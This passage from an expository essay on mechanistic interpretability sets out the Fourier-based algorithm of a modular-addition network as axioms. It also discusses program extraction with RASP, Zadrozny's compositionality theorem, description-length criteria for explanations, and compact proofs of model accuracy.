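The attention heads can supply the products. In this network, the proportions in which a head mixes information from the two number tokens are themselves waves in *a* and *b*, so the mixing multiplies waves together and gives terms such as cos *x* cos *y*. Two of the four heads work this way, while the other two mainly amplify the embeddings. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of such products at a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activations.

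Interventions supported this reading. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits sharply increased the loss, the measure of error used in training, and removing all five reduced the network to guessing. Keeping only these five lowered the loss by 70%. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that such tests replace one step at a time, so they do not show whether small errors build up over several steps.

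The same method showed when the algorithm developed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's results on training and test pairs barely changed, but removing the five frequencies increasingly damaged its answers on the training pairs. The network was therefore replacing memorised answers with computed ones well before its test accuracy rose.

### The account in full

Each frequency *k* places the numbers around a circle, with the number *n* at *kn*/113 of a full turn. The cosine and sine of that angle are the coordinates of the point. The account consists of four axioms, in which *k* takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52:

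- N1. At frequency *k*, the number *n* has the coordinates cos(2π*kn*/113) and sin(2π*kn*/113).
- N2. If the two numbers in an input have the coordinates (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′) at some frequency, the input has the coordinates (*xx*′ − *yy*′, *yx*′ + *xy*′) at that frequency.
- N3. If the input has the coordinates (*x*, *y*) and a possible answer *c* has the coordinates (*u*, *v*), that frequency contributes *xu* + *yv* to the score of *c*. The score of *c* is the sum of the five contributions.
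- N4. The network outputs *c* iff *c* has a higher score than every other number from 0 to 112.

N1 deals with the input parts, N2 is the rule of combination, and N3 and N4 select the output. N1 is shorthand for 113 axioms, one for each token, since the tokens have no structure from which their coordinates could follow. They are like names in this respect, each of which needs its own axiom like the one for "Asa". None of the axioms mentions the sum of *a* and *b*. It appears only in the derivation, which here answers the question of when the network outputs 37:

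1. By N4, the network outputs 37 iff 37 has a higher score than every other number.
2. By N1, N2 and the two formulas above, the input lies at the angle 2π*k*(*a* + *b*)/113 for each frequency *k*.
3. By N1, N3 and the formula cos(*x* − *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* + sin *x* sin *y*, the score of *c* is the sum of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) over the five frequencies.
4. A cosine is never more than 1, and it is 1 only at a whole number of full turns. So no score exceeds 5, and *c* scores 5 iff 113 divides *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) for all five values of *k*.
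5. A prime number that divides a product divides at least one of its factors. Since 113 is prime and does not divide 14, it can divide 14(*a* + *b* − *c*) only if it divides *a* + *b* − *c*. Conversely, if it divides *a* + *b* − *c*, it divides all five products.
6. Exactly one number from 0 to 112 differs from *a* + *b* by a multiple of 113, namely the remainder of *a* + *b*. That number scores 5 and all the others score less.
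7. So the network outputs 37 iff *a* + *b* leaves the remainder 37 on division by 113.

Line 7 is an output condition derived from axioms about parts, as the truth condition of "Asa runs" was earlier. But lines 4 to 6 are a small mathematical proof, which takes ingenuity that the earlier derivation didn't need. For a single pair of numbers, we can skip the proof, calculate all 113 scores and pick the highest.

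Line 5 would fail if the modulus were not prime. With a modulus of 112 instead of 113, frequency 14 would give the same score to any two answers that are 8 apart, because 14 × 8 = 112.

For *a* = 100 and *b* = 50, the positions on the five circles, in 113ths of a full turn, are as follows. For example, 14 × 100 is 1,400, which leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 113.

| Frequency | 100 | 50 | Input | 37 | 38 | Cosine for 37 | Cosine for 38 |
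|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | 22 | 66 | 66 | 80 | 1 | 0.712 |
| 35 | 110 | 55 | 52 | 52 | 87 | 1 | −0.367 |
| 41 | 32 | 16 | 48 | 48 | 89 | 1 | −0.651 |
| 42 | 19 | 66 | 85 | 85 | 14 | 1 | −0.692 |
| 52 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 55 | 1 | −0.969 |
| Score | | | | | | 5 | −1.967 |

On each circle, the input's position is the sum of the positions of 100 and 50, minus a full turn if the sum exceeds 113. This position matches that of 37 on every circle. The position of 38 is not close to the input's on any circle, and the score for 38 is about −1.97.

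The proof would work with one frequency, but a tiny error in the activations could then make the network choose a wrong answer. At frequency 14, for example, the wrong answer 29 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. Adding frequency 35 separates them, because 29 scores −0.990 there. When all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the closest wrong answers, 21 and 53, score about 2.59.

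N3 simplifies by counting all the frequencies equally, which the real network does not do. Judging by the coefficients Nanda and colleagues report, frequencies 42 and 52 count about one and a half times as much as the others. Unequal weights change the scores, but the same answer still scores highest as long as every weight is positive.

### The one-line account

A much shorter account of the same network is "it outputs *a* + *b* modulo 113". This account gives the same output as N1 to N4 for all 12,769 pairs, and one can derive it from them by repeating lines 1 to 7 for every answer. It is also the correctness condition for the task, so anyone who accepts it can see that the network is right. But it leaves out the scores of the wrong answers and what would happen if someone removed frequency 14.

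The longer account covers both of those, but it omits the individual weights, the heads that do the multiplying and the 79 neurons that no single-frequency formula fits well. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and the account does not cover the remaining 5%. That remainder doesn't seem necessary for the network's performance, since test loss fell when Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with the weighted sum. Whether the extra content of N1 to N4 is worth having depends on whether an account must match the network's inner structure as well as its outputs.

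Neither account contains component labels. The researchers found 44 neurons that work at frequency 14, but N1 to N4 do not describe what each one contributes. The researchers could not have found the five frequencies from the outputs alone, since any selection of frequencies from 1 to 56 leads to the same line 7. They trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and all four used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each (2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network). The one-line account fits all five networks equally well, while N1 needs a different list of frequencies for each.

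Other training settings may change more than the list. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms, and that one-layer networks without attention use every available frequency, which would be 56 here. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric formulas in a very different network, an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

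### The same axioms for multiplication

Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but researchers who looked for waves in these networks found that they used all frequencies, and could not find a readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the researchers looked for the wrong waves.

Multiplication modulo a prime can be rewritten as addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number except 0. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying two numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. When the researchers ordered the tokens by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into groups by frequency, as they do for addition.

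An account of such a network could keep N2 and N3 and replace *n* in N1 with its exponent. There are 112 exponents for the modulus 113, so 112 would also replace 113 in N1. Line 5 would need a new argument, because 112 is not prime and a frequency such as 14 would produce ties that the other frequencies would have to break.

The choice of vocabulary therefore affects whether anyone finds a short account. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies how networks learn other group operations, also notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. It proposes a more general algorithm that covers both permutations and modular addition. The algorithm represents each element by a matrix and combines elements by multiplying their matrices. N1 and N2 are a special case, since rotations of a circle can be written as matrices.

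### Automata, trees and ordinary code

Nanda and colleagues found the right vocabulary by hand. Other researchers choose a language in advance and then search for an account written in it. Palumbo and colleagues define a mechanistic interpretation as a program in some human-readable language, but they don't specify the language, because what counts as readable depends on the person and the subject matter.

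One of the oldest choices is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and moves to a next state determined by that symbol and its current state. Researchers were already extracting automata from recurrent networks in the 1990s, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Automata suit these networks because a recurrent network also reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed set of activations, which researchers can sort into a limited number of states.

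A finite automaton with two states can determine whether a string of any length contains an even number of 1s. But no finite automaton can check brackets that may nest to any depth, because it would have to track an unlimited number of open brackets. A finite automaton can add modulo 113 with 113 states, one for each running total, but it needs a transition for every combination of state and token, which makes 12,769 in all. A table of the answers for every pair of numbers would have just as many entries, though the automaton can also add longer lists.

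A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an output. It can express any function of a fixed number of features, but it can't repeat a step to handle longer inputs. Its size also depends on which questions it can use. If each question concerns only one of the two numbers, such as "is *a* greater than 56?", a tree for addition modulo 113 needs a separate endpoint for each of the 12,769 pairs, because changing either number alone always changes the answer. Trees work better for a single step whose inputs are already informative. Palumbo and colleagues used them for such a step, the second half of a network that determines whether logical formulas can be true.

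Ordinary code can express anything a computer can calculate, including loops that run for as long as the input requires. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) extract Python programs from a transformer they designed for the purpose. Each of its attention heads copies one value from one position, and each of its small calculating modules takes only two numbers as input. One procedure checks whether a head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest recent value. Another searches for a formula that fits each module's inputs and outputs.

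The programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, but on one of the other four they were right only 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formulas could not express, such as recognising palindromes, so this success rate applies only to tasks the formulas can express. The extracted code can also be hard to read. For comparing the last two bits, it is a string of sums and products with coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.41. It simplifies algebraically to *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are the same. The simplified formula is easier to understand, but it no longer follows the network's steps.

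### RASP, and programs extracted from ordinary transformers

RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing, is a programming language from 2021 whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Its "select" operation determines how strongly each position draws on the others, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions, much as an attention head does. Elementwise operations then transform the values at each position separately, as a layer of neurons does. A RASP program has a fixed number of lines but works on inputs of any length. To find the most common letter in "banana", a program averages over all positions, which gives shares of 3/6 for *a*, 2/6 for *n* and 1/6 for *b*, and uses these shares as the logits.

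Researchers can compile a RASP program into a transformer and so obtain a network whose account they know in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes collections of 121 and 86 such programs for testing interpretability methods. The opposite direction, from a normally trained transformer to a short program, is harder. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, automated it in two steps:

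1. They rewrite the whole network as a program in their own dialect of RASP. The rewriting is exact if a fixed linear operation can stand in for layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations according to how spread out they are. The program has lines for every path through the network, so it can be enormous.
2. They remove every line whose removal hardly affects the output, and replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations from a library, such as "the same symbol" or "the previous position", where this works.

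For the most common letter, the first step turned a one-layer network into 56 lines and a four-layer network into 16,201,616. The second step reduced both to equivalent three-line programs.

Huang and colleagues trained small networks on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network's predictions throughout the string on at least 90% of inputs. The method succeeded on 17 of the 22 tasks where a network handled the longer strings: all eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and nine of 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. It failed on all six tasks where no network handled the longer strings.

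One of the languages consists of correctly matched brackets nested at most four deep. At each point the network outputs the symbols that may come next, and the extracted program amounts to three output conditions:

- An opening bracket may come next iff the opening brackets so far outnumber the closing ones by less than four.
- A closing bracket may come next iff there have been more opening than closing brackets.
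- The string may end iff there have been equally many of each.

Huang and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign that networks that can't handle longer strings do not contain a short program. This is plausible, but it does not explain every failure. The method worked for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but failed for three because the replacement for layer normalisation did not work there. Success also depends on which inputs are included. When the researchers required a match only on strings of the training length, the method succeeded for some of the networks on which it had failed before.

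Most other work on transformer internals looks for circuits, the sets of network parts and connections responsible for some behaviour. A circuit usually applies to one input template. For example, a network can copy a string that has no repeated symbols by finding the symbol it has just written in the original string and outputting the one after it. A circuit for this needs a connection to every position where that symbol might be, whereas a program needs only one rule for all positions and lengths.

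These programs come closer than circuits to an account in the sense used here, but they still label components, since each attention head or layer of neurons that survives the pruning is assigned an operation. They don't label single neurons, though. Earlier translations of transformers into logic produced a formula for every dimension of the network's activations, and most of those dimensions have no clear meaning on their own. The variables in Huang and colleagues' programs instead refer mostly to tokens and positions.

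An account written in RASP may still explain nothing. RASP allows any function as an elementwise operation, so a program for addition modulo 113 could bring the two numbers together in one line and look up their sum in a table in the next.

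## Ruling out accounts that merely list the answers

A table of all the sums modulo 113 can be written to look like a compositional account. Each number gets an axiom with 113 rows, one for each number that may follow it. In the axiom for "100", the row for "50" contains 37 and the row for "51" contains 38. A single rule gives the output as the entry in the first number's axiom at the row for the second number. Each number has the same axiom in every input where it comes first, and the output follows from the numbers and their order. But the axioms are just the 12,769 answers sorted into groups, and a network with random weights would have an account of exactly the same form.

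Counting axioms does not reveal that the table merely lists the answers here. The count did work for ten names and ten verbs, where the theory of words needed 22 axioms instead of 102. Here the table needs 113 axioms and one rule, for a total of 114 statements, while N1 to N4 come to 116 when written out for every token.

### Zadrozny's theorem

The trick works for any language. Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that every assignment of meanings to expressions has a compositional encoding. Let *m* be the original assignment, so that *m*(*s*) is the meaning of the expression *s*, and write *s.t* for *s* followed by *t*. Whatever *m* may be, there is a new assignment μ such that

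μ(*s.t*) = μ(*s*)(μ(*t*)) and μ(*s*)(*s*) = *m*(*s*).

In the first equation, the new meaning of *s* is a function, and applying it to the new meaning of *t* gives the new meaning of the whole, which makes μ compositional. In the second, applying the new meaning of *s* to *s* itself gives back its original meaning, so *m* can be recovered from μ.

The proof exploits the mathematical notion of a function, which is any set of pairs that assigns one value to each argument. No formula needs to connect the values. The new meaning of *s* is therefore a table, which Zadrozny fills in as follows:

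1. One row pairs *s* with *m*(*s*).
2. For each *t* that can follow *s*, another row pairs μ(*t*) with μ(*s.t*).
3. Every expression, simple or complex, gets such a table.

Both equations hold because the tables contain a row for every case. The only difficulty is that the tables refer to one another in circles. If an expression can follow itself, its table has to appear inside itself, which ordinary set theory doesn't allow. Zadrozny uses a version of set theory that allows this and guarantees exactly one solution for every system of definitions like this one.

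One of his examples is "high seas", which means the open sea, whatever its height. In the table for "high", one row maps "wall" to a high wall and another maps "seas" to the open sea. We want to say that "high" has its normal meaning with "wall" and "building" but is part of an idiom with "seas". The definition of compositionality cannot express this difference, because it allows any function, including one defined case by case.

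Pelletier's *Semantic Compositionality* gives a worse example. "My house is large" has its usual meaning, but "My house is yellow" means that the speaker's turtle is yellow, because colour words always describe the speaker's favourite pet. This also satisfies the definition. Requiring the function to be computable doesn't exclude such cases, since Zadrozny shows that if a program can compute the original meanings, a program can compute the new ones. A stricter proposal that Pelletier mentions, that any normal person should be able to compute the function, wouldn't exclude lists either, because most people would find it easier to look up a row in a table than to add five cosines.

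### Objections from sameness of meaning

Critics replied that Zadrozny had obtained compositionality by changing the meanings. Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, starts from a test. An assignment of meanings is not compositional if two expressions have the same meaning, but exchanging one for the other changes the meaning of a larger expression. He takes an example from the literature:

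- A man is walking in the park. He whistles.
- It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park. He whistles.

The opening sentences have the same truth condition, but "He" can refer back to the man in the park only in the first text. So if the meaning of a sentence is its truth condition, the meaning of a text is not compositional. The semanticists who raised the problem solved it with a richer notion of meaning, on which the two opening sentences differ. Zadrozny's encoding removes the problem without any such theory. Because each table has a row for the expression itself, no two expressions have the same new meaning, so the test has nothing to exchange. Westerståhl points out that it is simpler to let the new meaning of each expression be the pair consisting of the expression and its old meaning. That assignment is also compositional, but it is clearly not a discovery about language.

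Kazmi and Pelletier raised two objections in the same year. Lappin and Zadrozny (2000) report and answer them in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*. The first was that μ replaces the original meanings with functions and so no longer gives the meanings of the language. Lappin and Zadrozny reply that semanticists routinely replace simple meanings with functions, and that the original meanings can still be recovered. The second was that an assignment on which every expression means itself would do just as well. They reply that such an assignment contains no information about meaning, whereas μ does.

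Lappin and Zadrozny also prove a theorem about sameness of meaning. They vary the construction by replacing the row for *s* itself with a row for an end-of-expression marker, so the table no longer contains *s*. If two expressions have the same original meaning and can replace each other everywhere, their tables now have the same rows, so they have the same new meaning. The two opening sentences about the park still get different new meanings, but no compositional assignment could give them the same one. Requiring them to mean the same adds a condition that the usual definition does not contain.

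This shows that the encoding need not destroy all sameness of meaning, but it doesn't address Westerståhl's objection that the encoding gives no reason for the new meanings. His defence of compositionality also depends on having firm views about what both the parts and the wholes mean, so that those views can conflict. Linguists often have such views, but a researcher who explains a network on Davidson's pattern has evidence only about outputs on whole inputs, and treats whatever the account assigns to tokens as a construct. Compositionality therefore constrains accounts of networks even less than it constrains theories of language.

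Suppose a network accepts both "7" and "seven" as input. An account that gives them the same axiom implies that exchanging them never changes the output, so one counterexample refutes it. An account with a separate table for each token does not imply this, so the same counterexample would not refute it.

### Restricting the rules

Zadrozny concluded that the rules of combination must come from a restricted class, and illustrated this with numerals. One grammar adds digits at the end, so that 754 is 75 followed by 4. The value of the whole is ten times the first part plus the last digit. Another grammar adds digits at the front, so that 754 is 7 followed by 54. The 7 counts for 700 because two digits follow it, and would count for 70 if only one did.

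If we leave out numerals with zeros, a function defined by cases can handle the second grammar. It multiplies the first digit by 10 if the rest is below 10, by 100 if the rest is between 10 and 99, and so on, then adds the rest. (With zeros, no function of the values would work, because 5 and 05 have the same value but 75 and 705 do not.) A polynomial, which can only add and multiply the two values and fixed numbers, cannot handle this grammar. To be right on a long enough range, it would have to be identical to the formula for that range, which is wrong on the others. So if the rules must be polynomials, only the first grammar has a compositional semantics.

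This restriction is too weak for a finite domain, because a polynomial of high enough degree can take any values at finitely many points. Since 113 is prime, every table of answers modulo 113 has a polynomial that reproduces it. That polynomial has up to 12,769 coefficients, as many as the table has rows. Zadrozny suggests allowing only polynomials of the first degree. That would exclude most tables and keep *a* + *b*, but it would also exclude N2, which multiplies coordinates. He leaves open which class is right in general.

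### Counting bits

We can allow every rule and penalise each for its length, instead of choosing a class of rules by hand. Under the statistician Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, the best theory of some data minimises the theory's length plus the length of the data when encoded with the theory's help, both measured in bits.

An answer between 0 and 112 takes log₂ 113 bits, or about 6.82. If the rows are in a fixed order, the table can omit the pairs, and its 12,769 answers take about 87,090 bits. In Python, the rule is "(a+b)%113", where "%" gives the remainder. That is nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits per character.

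Suppose a network gets 128 pairs wrong, about 1% of them, without any pattern. Each exception takes 13.64 bits for the pair and 6.82 for the output, so the list of exceptions takes about 2,620 bits. The rule and its exceptions take about 2,690 bits, or 3% of the length of the table. An exception requires three numbers and a row of the table requires one, so the rule with its exceptions stays shorter than the table until almost a third of the pairs are exceptions.

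Unlike compositionality, this standard excludes nearly all possible tables. There are far fewer short descriptions than tables, so whichever code we fix in advance, fewer than one in 100,000 tables has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the full list. For a network whose answers were picked at random, the list is almost certainly about as short as any account can be.

The network's weights aren't a good account either, although they determine every output. The embeddings of the 113 number tokens alone contain 14,464 weights, more than the table has rows. At 32 bits per weight, these embeddings take five times as many bits as the table.

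The description-length criterion also excludes the clause "and 2 + 2 = 4", which Davidson's requirement of lawlikeness could not remove from the truth condition of "Marie sleeps". The clause lengthens the theory without correcting any errors. Changing the rule to "(a+b+0)%113" likewise adds 16 bits with no benefit.

Counting bits also gives researchers a reason to look for patterns in errors. For the invented network that outputs 0 whenever the first number is 99, listing the 90 exceptions takes about 1,500 bits, while adding "0 if a==99 else " to the rule takes 128.

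Zadrozny (2000), in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, made shortness part of the definition of compositionality. In his example, ten verbs and 100 nouns make 1,000 phrases, all with regular meanings except "kick bucket", which means to die. A plain list of the phrases with their meanings takes 18,000 symbols. A compositional encoding that restates the list in tables takes roughly 30,000. A program that groups words into classes whenever this shortens the total produces an encoding of fewer than 300 symbols. That encoding has separate rules for the regular phrases and the idiom, a distinction that could not be drawn for "high seas".

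Which account is shorter depends on the data it has to cover. If the data are only the network's outputs, the one-line rule is shorter than N1 to N4, which need about 22 bits just to pick five frequencies out of 56. If the data include the scores of the wrong answers, the one-line rule needs a long correction, and N1 to N4 can be shorter overall.

### Rewriting a network into simpler parts

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the principle to explanations of networks. The data are the network's behaviour, and the cost of describing it has two parts:

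total length = complexity of the explanation + information needed to correct it.

For the network with 128 errors, the rule has a complexity of 72 bits and the correction takes 2,620 bits. Gauderis and colleagues let the user decide how much error is acceptable and look for the least complex explanation within that limit. They do not minimise the sum of the two figures, because researchers have the network itself rather than noisy observations of it. A user who accepts errors on 2% of pairs would keep the rule and drop the exceptions, which shortens the explanation but means a reader can no longer derive where the network goes wrong. Gauderis and colleagues also require an explanation to match the network's internal mechanisms as well as its outputs.

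Compressive refinement, a proposed method for finding shorter explanations, rewrites a network as a different arrangement of parts that computes the same function and takes fewer bits to describe. The description covers the contents of the parts and the connections between them. Splitting a complicated part into simple ones shortens the contents but adds connections, so further splitting eventually stops shortening the description as a whole.

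The example is a small linear classifier that takes 64 numbers as input and computes scores for two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each part or connection counts as 16.

| Arrangement | Weights | Parts and connections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part computes all four scores | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| A shared part feeds both an animal part and a colour part | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
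| The shared part feeds only the animal part | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

The last step removes one connection and its eight weights. This leaves the function unchanged only if the colour part didn't use that connection. The step saves only 80 bits, but a reader can now see that the colour scores don't depend on the inputs to the animal part.

Two linear parts in a row are equivalent to a single one, so merging the shared part with the animal part would replace 136 weights with 64 and shorten the description further, to 1,136 bits. But the shorter description would leave out an intermediate step that the network performs.

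### Whether shorter accounts are easier to understand

Gauderis and colleagues distinguish the length needed to describe a network's parts from the length needed to relate those parts to human concepts. A rewriting improves the explanation only if it shortens the first at least as much as it lengthens the second, so they do not claim that every shorter description is easier to understand. The second length depends on the reader, and they offer no way to measure it. They prove that shorter is always better under a code that never gives a shorter description to something harder to interpret, but that condition assumes the link between length and intelligibility that we wanted to establish. In support of the link, they cite studies in which compressed networks were easier to interpret, and a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that performs well.

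A short account of a network's outputs can fail to explain them. For example, a network could output, for inputs *a* and *b*, the digit of π at position 113*a* + *b*. A short program produces all its outputs, but a reader would have to calculate thousands of digits to derive one output, and would learn nothing about why 100 and 50 give one digit and 100 and 51 another. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of human readers.

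The length of an account also depends on the language it is written in. If the letter T abbreviates the whole table of sums, the table is one character long. Researchers therefore have to fix the language before they examine the network, just as they have to fix the domain before they test a rule. Zadrozny's claim that description length does not depend on the language rests on a theorem that allows lengths to differ by up to the length of a translator from one language to the other. Only an enormous translator could close a gap of 84,000 bits between a table and a rule with exceptions. But a change of language could easily reverse a difference of 50 bits between two short rules, so small differences in length are weak evidence.

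Even with a fixed code, there is no general method for finding the shortest description, so a failed search does not prove that no short account exists. Researchers found a short account of the multiplication networks after earlier searches had failed, but it is short only for a reader who already knows what a discrete logarithm is.

### Other virtues of explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat simplicity as one of about a dozen virtues of explanations. They collect these virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science and define most of them by formulas. For a network that adds perfectly, several of the virtues fail to distinguish the complete list of answers from the rule for addition.

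| Virtue | What it measures | List | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probability of the observed outputs, given the explanation | 1 | 1 |
| Co-explanation | How much likelier it makes the outputs together than one by one | 0 | 0 |
| Falsifiability | Whether it makes testable predictions | Yes | Yes |
| Conciseness | Its description length | 87,090 bits | 72 bits |
| Complexity | Length of the shortest program that generates it | Short | Short |
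| Lawfulness | Whether it appeals to general laws about networks | No | No |

Co-explanation does not favour the rule over the list, even though the rule covers all the pairs at once, because the formula given assigns zero to any explanation that makes each output certain. Complexity also fails to separate them, because a very short program can print the whole list. Parsimony, another measure of simplicity, counts the entities in an explanation, and it is unclear whether the list counts as one table or 12,769 answers. Only conciseness clearly separates the list from the rule, as long as we measure the list as written.

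Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation *E* has this virtue if no small edit increases

log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*.

With logarithms to base 2 and description length as the measure of complexity, this quantity is the negative of the total description length, because the logarithm of the accuracy gives the number of bits needed to correct the explanation. Deleting a row shortens the list by 6.82 bits, but leaves 113 possible answers for that pair, so the correction takes 6.82 bits. The total stays the same even if we delete every row. Deleting the "3" from "(a+b)%113" shortens the formula by eight bits but makes most of the outputs wrong.

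A full record of the network's calculation on each input does no better than the list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation". They grant that it is accurate, causal and falsifiable, but reject it as a good explanation mainly because it compresses nothing. They consider simplicity one of the three most important virtues of an explanation, but say that how best to measure it for interpretability is still an open question. Their best evidence that the choice of measure matters comes from Ayonrinde's earlier work on sparse autoencoders. Counting active features, a form of parsimony, had allowed the autoencoders to split one feature into many. Ayonrinde and colleagues reported that using description length instead avoided unwanted splitting and gave a principled way to choose the number of features.

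The other two virtues they rank highest are being hard to vary and fruitfulness, which means success with data that weren't available when the explanation was written. A complete list leaves no new pairs to predict, but researchers rarely have one. Suppose researchers have run the adding network on 3,831 pairs, 30% of the total. A list of those outputs is perfectly accurate but gives no answer for the other 8,938 pairs. The rule predicts an answer for each of them, and any of those predictions could turn out to be wrong.

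## Checking that the account gets the outputs right

Researchers can check the rule for addition modulo 113 on the other 8,938 pairs by running the network on all of them. Most domains, such as the more than 10²⁰ strings of up to 20 symbols, are too large for that. For these, researchers can test the account on a random sample of inputs, or reason from the network's weights about outputs that nobody has computed.

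### What a random sample shows

Suppose an account and a network agree on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from the domain. If they disagree on a share *p* of the domain, each draw misses the disagreements with probability 1 − *p*, and all 10,000 draws miss them with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That probability is 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003.

So if the error rate were above 0.03%, a sample without errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. Statisticians say the error rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. For other large samples without errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the upper bound at 95% confidence, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million trials without an error.

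A small share of a large domain can still be a lot of inputs. For example, 0.03% of 10²⁰ strings is 3 × 10¹⁶ strings. The calculation also assumes that the researchers chose the account before they drew the sample. If they try many accounts on one sample and report the one that passes, that account may have passed by luck.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the sample came from. The invented network should output the last digit of a sum but outputs 0 whenever the first number is 99. It gets nine in ten of those sums wrong, since 0 is the right last digit for the rest. Suppose researchers test it on school exercises in which one sum in 100,000 begins with 99. A sample of 10,000 exercises then has a 91% chance of containing no errors, and the bound of 0.03% holds for the exercises. But suppose a shop uses the same network to check the last digits of its totals, half of the sums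 begin with 99, and the second prices are evenly spread. The network will then get nine-tenths of that half wrong, which is 45% of all the sums.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A sample treats the network as a black box, so the one-line rule for addition and the four axioms N1 to N4 get the same bound. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the explanation do some of the work. Their method produces a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, in four steps:

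1. Researchers work out by ordinary interpretability methods what the parts of the network do.
2. They write a program that takes the network's weights and calculates a number. The program uses the explanation to handle many inputs together. Wherever the explanation is silent, it assumes that the unexplained part does as much damage as it could.
3. They prove by hand that this number can never exceed the accuracy of the network, whatever weights the program receives.
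4. They run the program on the trained network, and the result is the guaranteed minimum.

The proof in step 3 covers all networks with the same architecture, so a mistaken explanation leads to a low guaranteed minimum accuracy but can't make the guarantee false. A program can find the exact accuracy by running the network on every input, but this takes a very long time. It can also return 0 immediately, which is a valid but uninformative minimum for any network. A good explanation makes it possible to prove a high minimum with little computation.

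Accuracy measures how often the network's output meets the correctness condition, so the method directly tests accounts that say the network does its task correctly. For example, if a network meant to find the largest of several numbers has a guaranteed accuracy of 95%, the account "it outputs the largest number" correctly predicts the network's output for at least 95% of inputs.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

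Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks on this task, each from different random starting weights. The input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 16,777,216 possible inputs. Each network has one attention head and no layer of neurons. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

The networks work in two steps. First, the head attends more to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 40, 41, 7, the number 41 gets about 77% of the attention, 40 gets about 23%, and the other two get almost none. Second, the head copies what it attends to into the scores for the possible answers, so 41 gets the highest score. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

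Gross and colleagues wrote 102 programs that use this explanation to different degrees. The table gives results for some of these programs, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
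| The same, without a trick for adding up parts | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify how the head compares numbers | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the explanation's account of its structure. Running the network on every sequence explains nothing, so all 2³⁰ parameters remain, one score for each of 64 answers on each of 2²⁴ sequences.

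The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It relies on attention taking a weighted average. In the sequence 12, 40, 41, 7, a mixture of 12 and 40 can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would on its own. If the network is right on sequences such as 12, 12, 41, 7 and 40, 40, 41, 7, it must also be right on the original sequence. So the program only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other.

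The third proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The program groups all numbers well below the largest and treats each as if it were the most harmful member of the group. This is faster, but it counts as errors many sequences that the network gets right.

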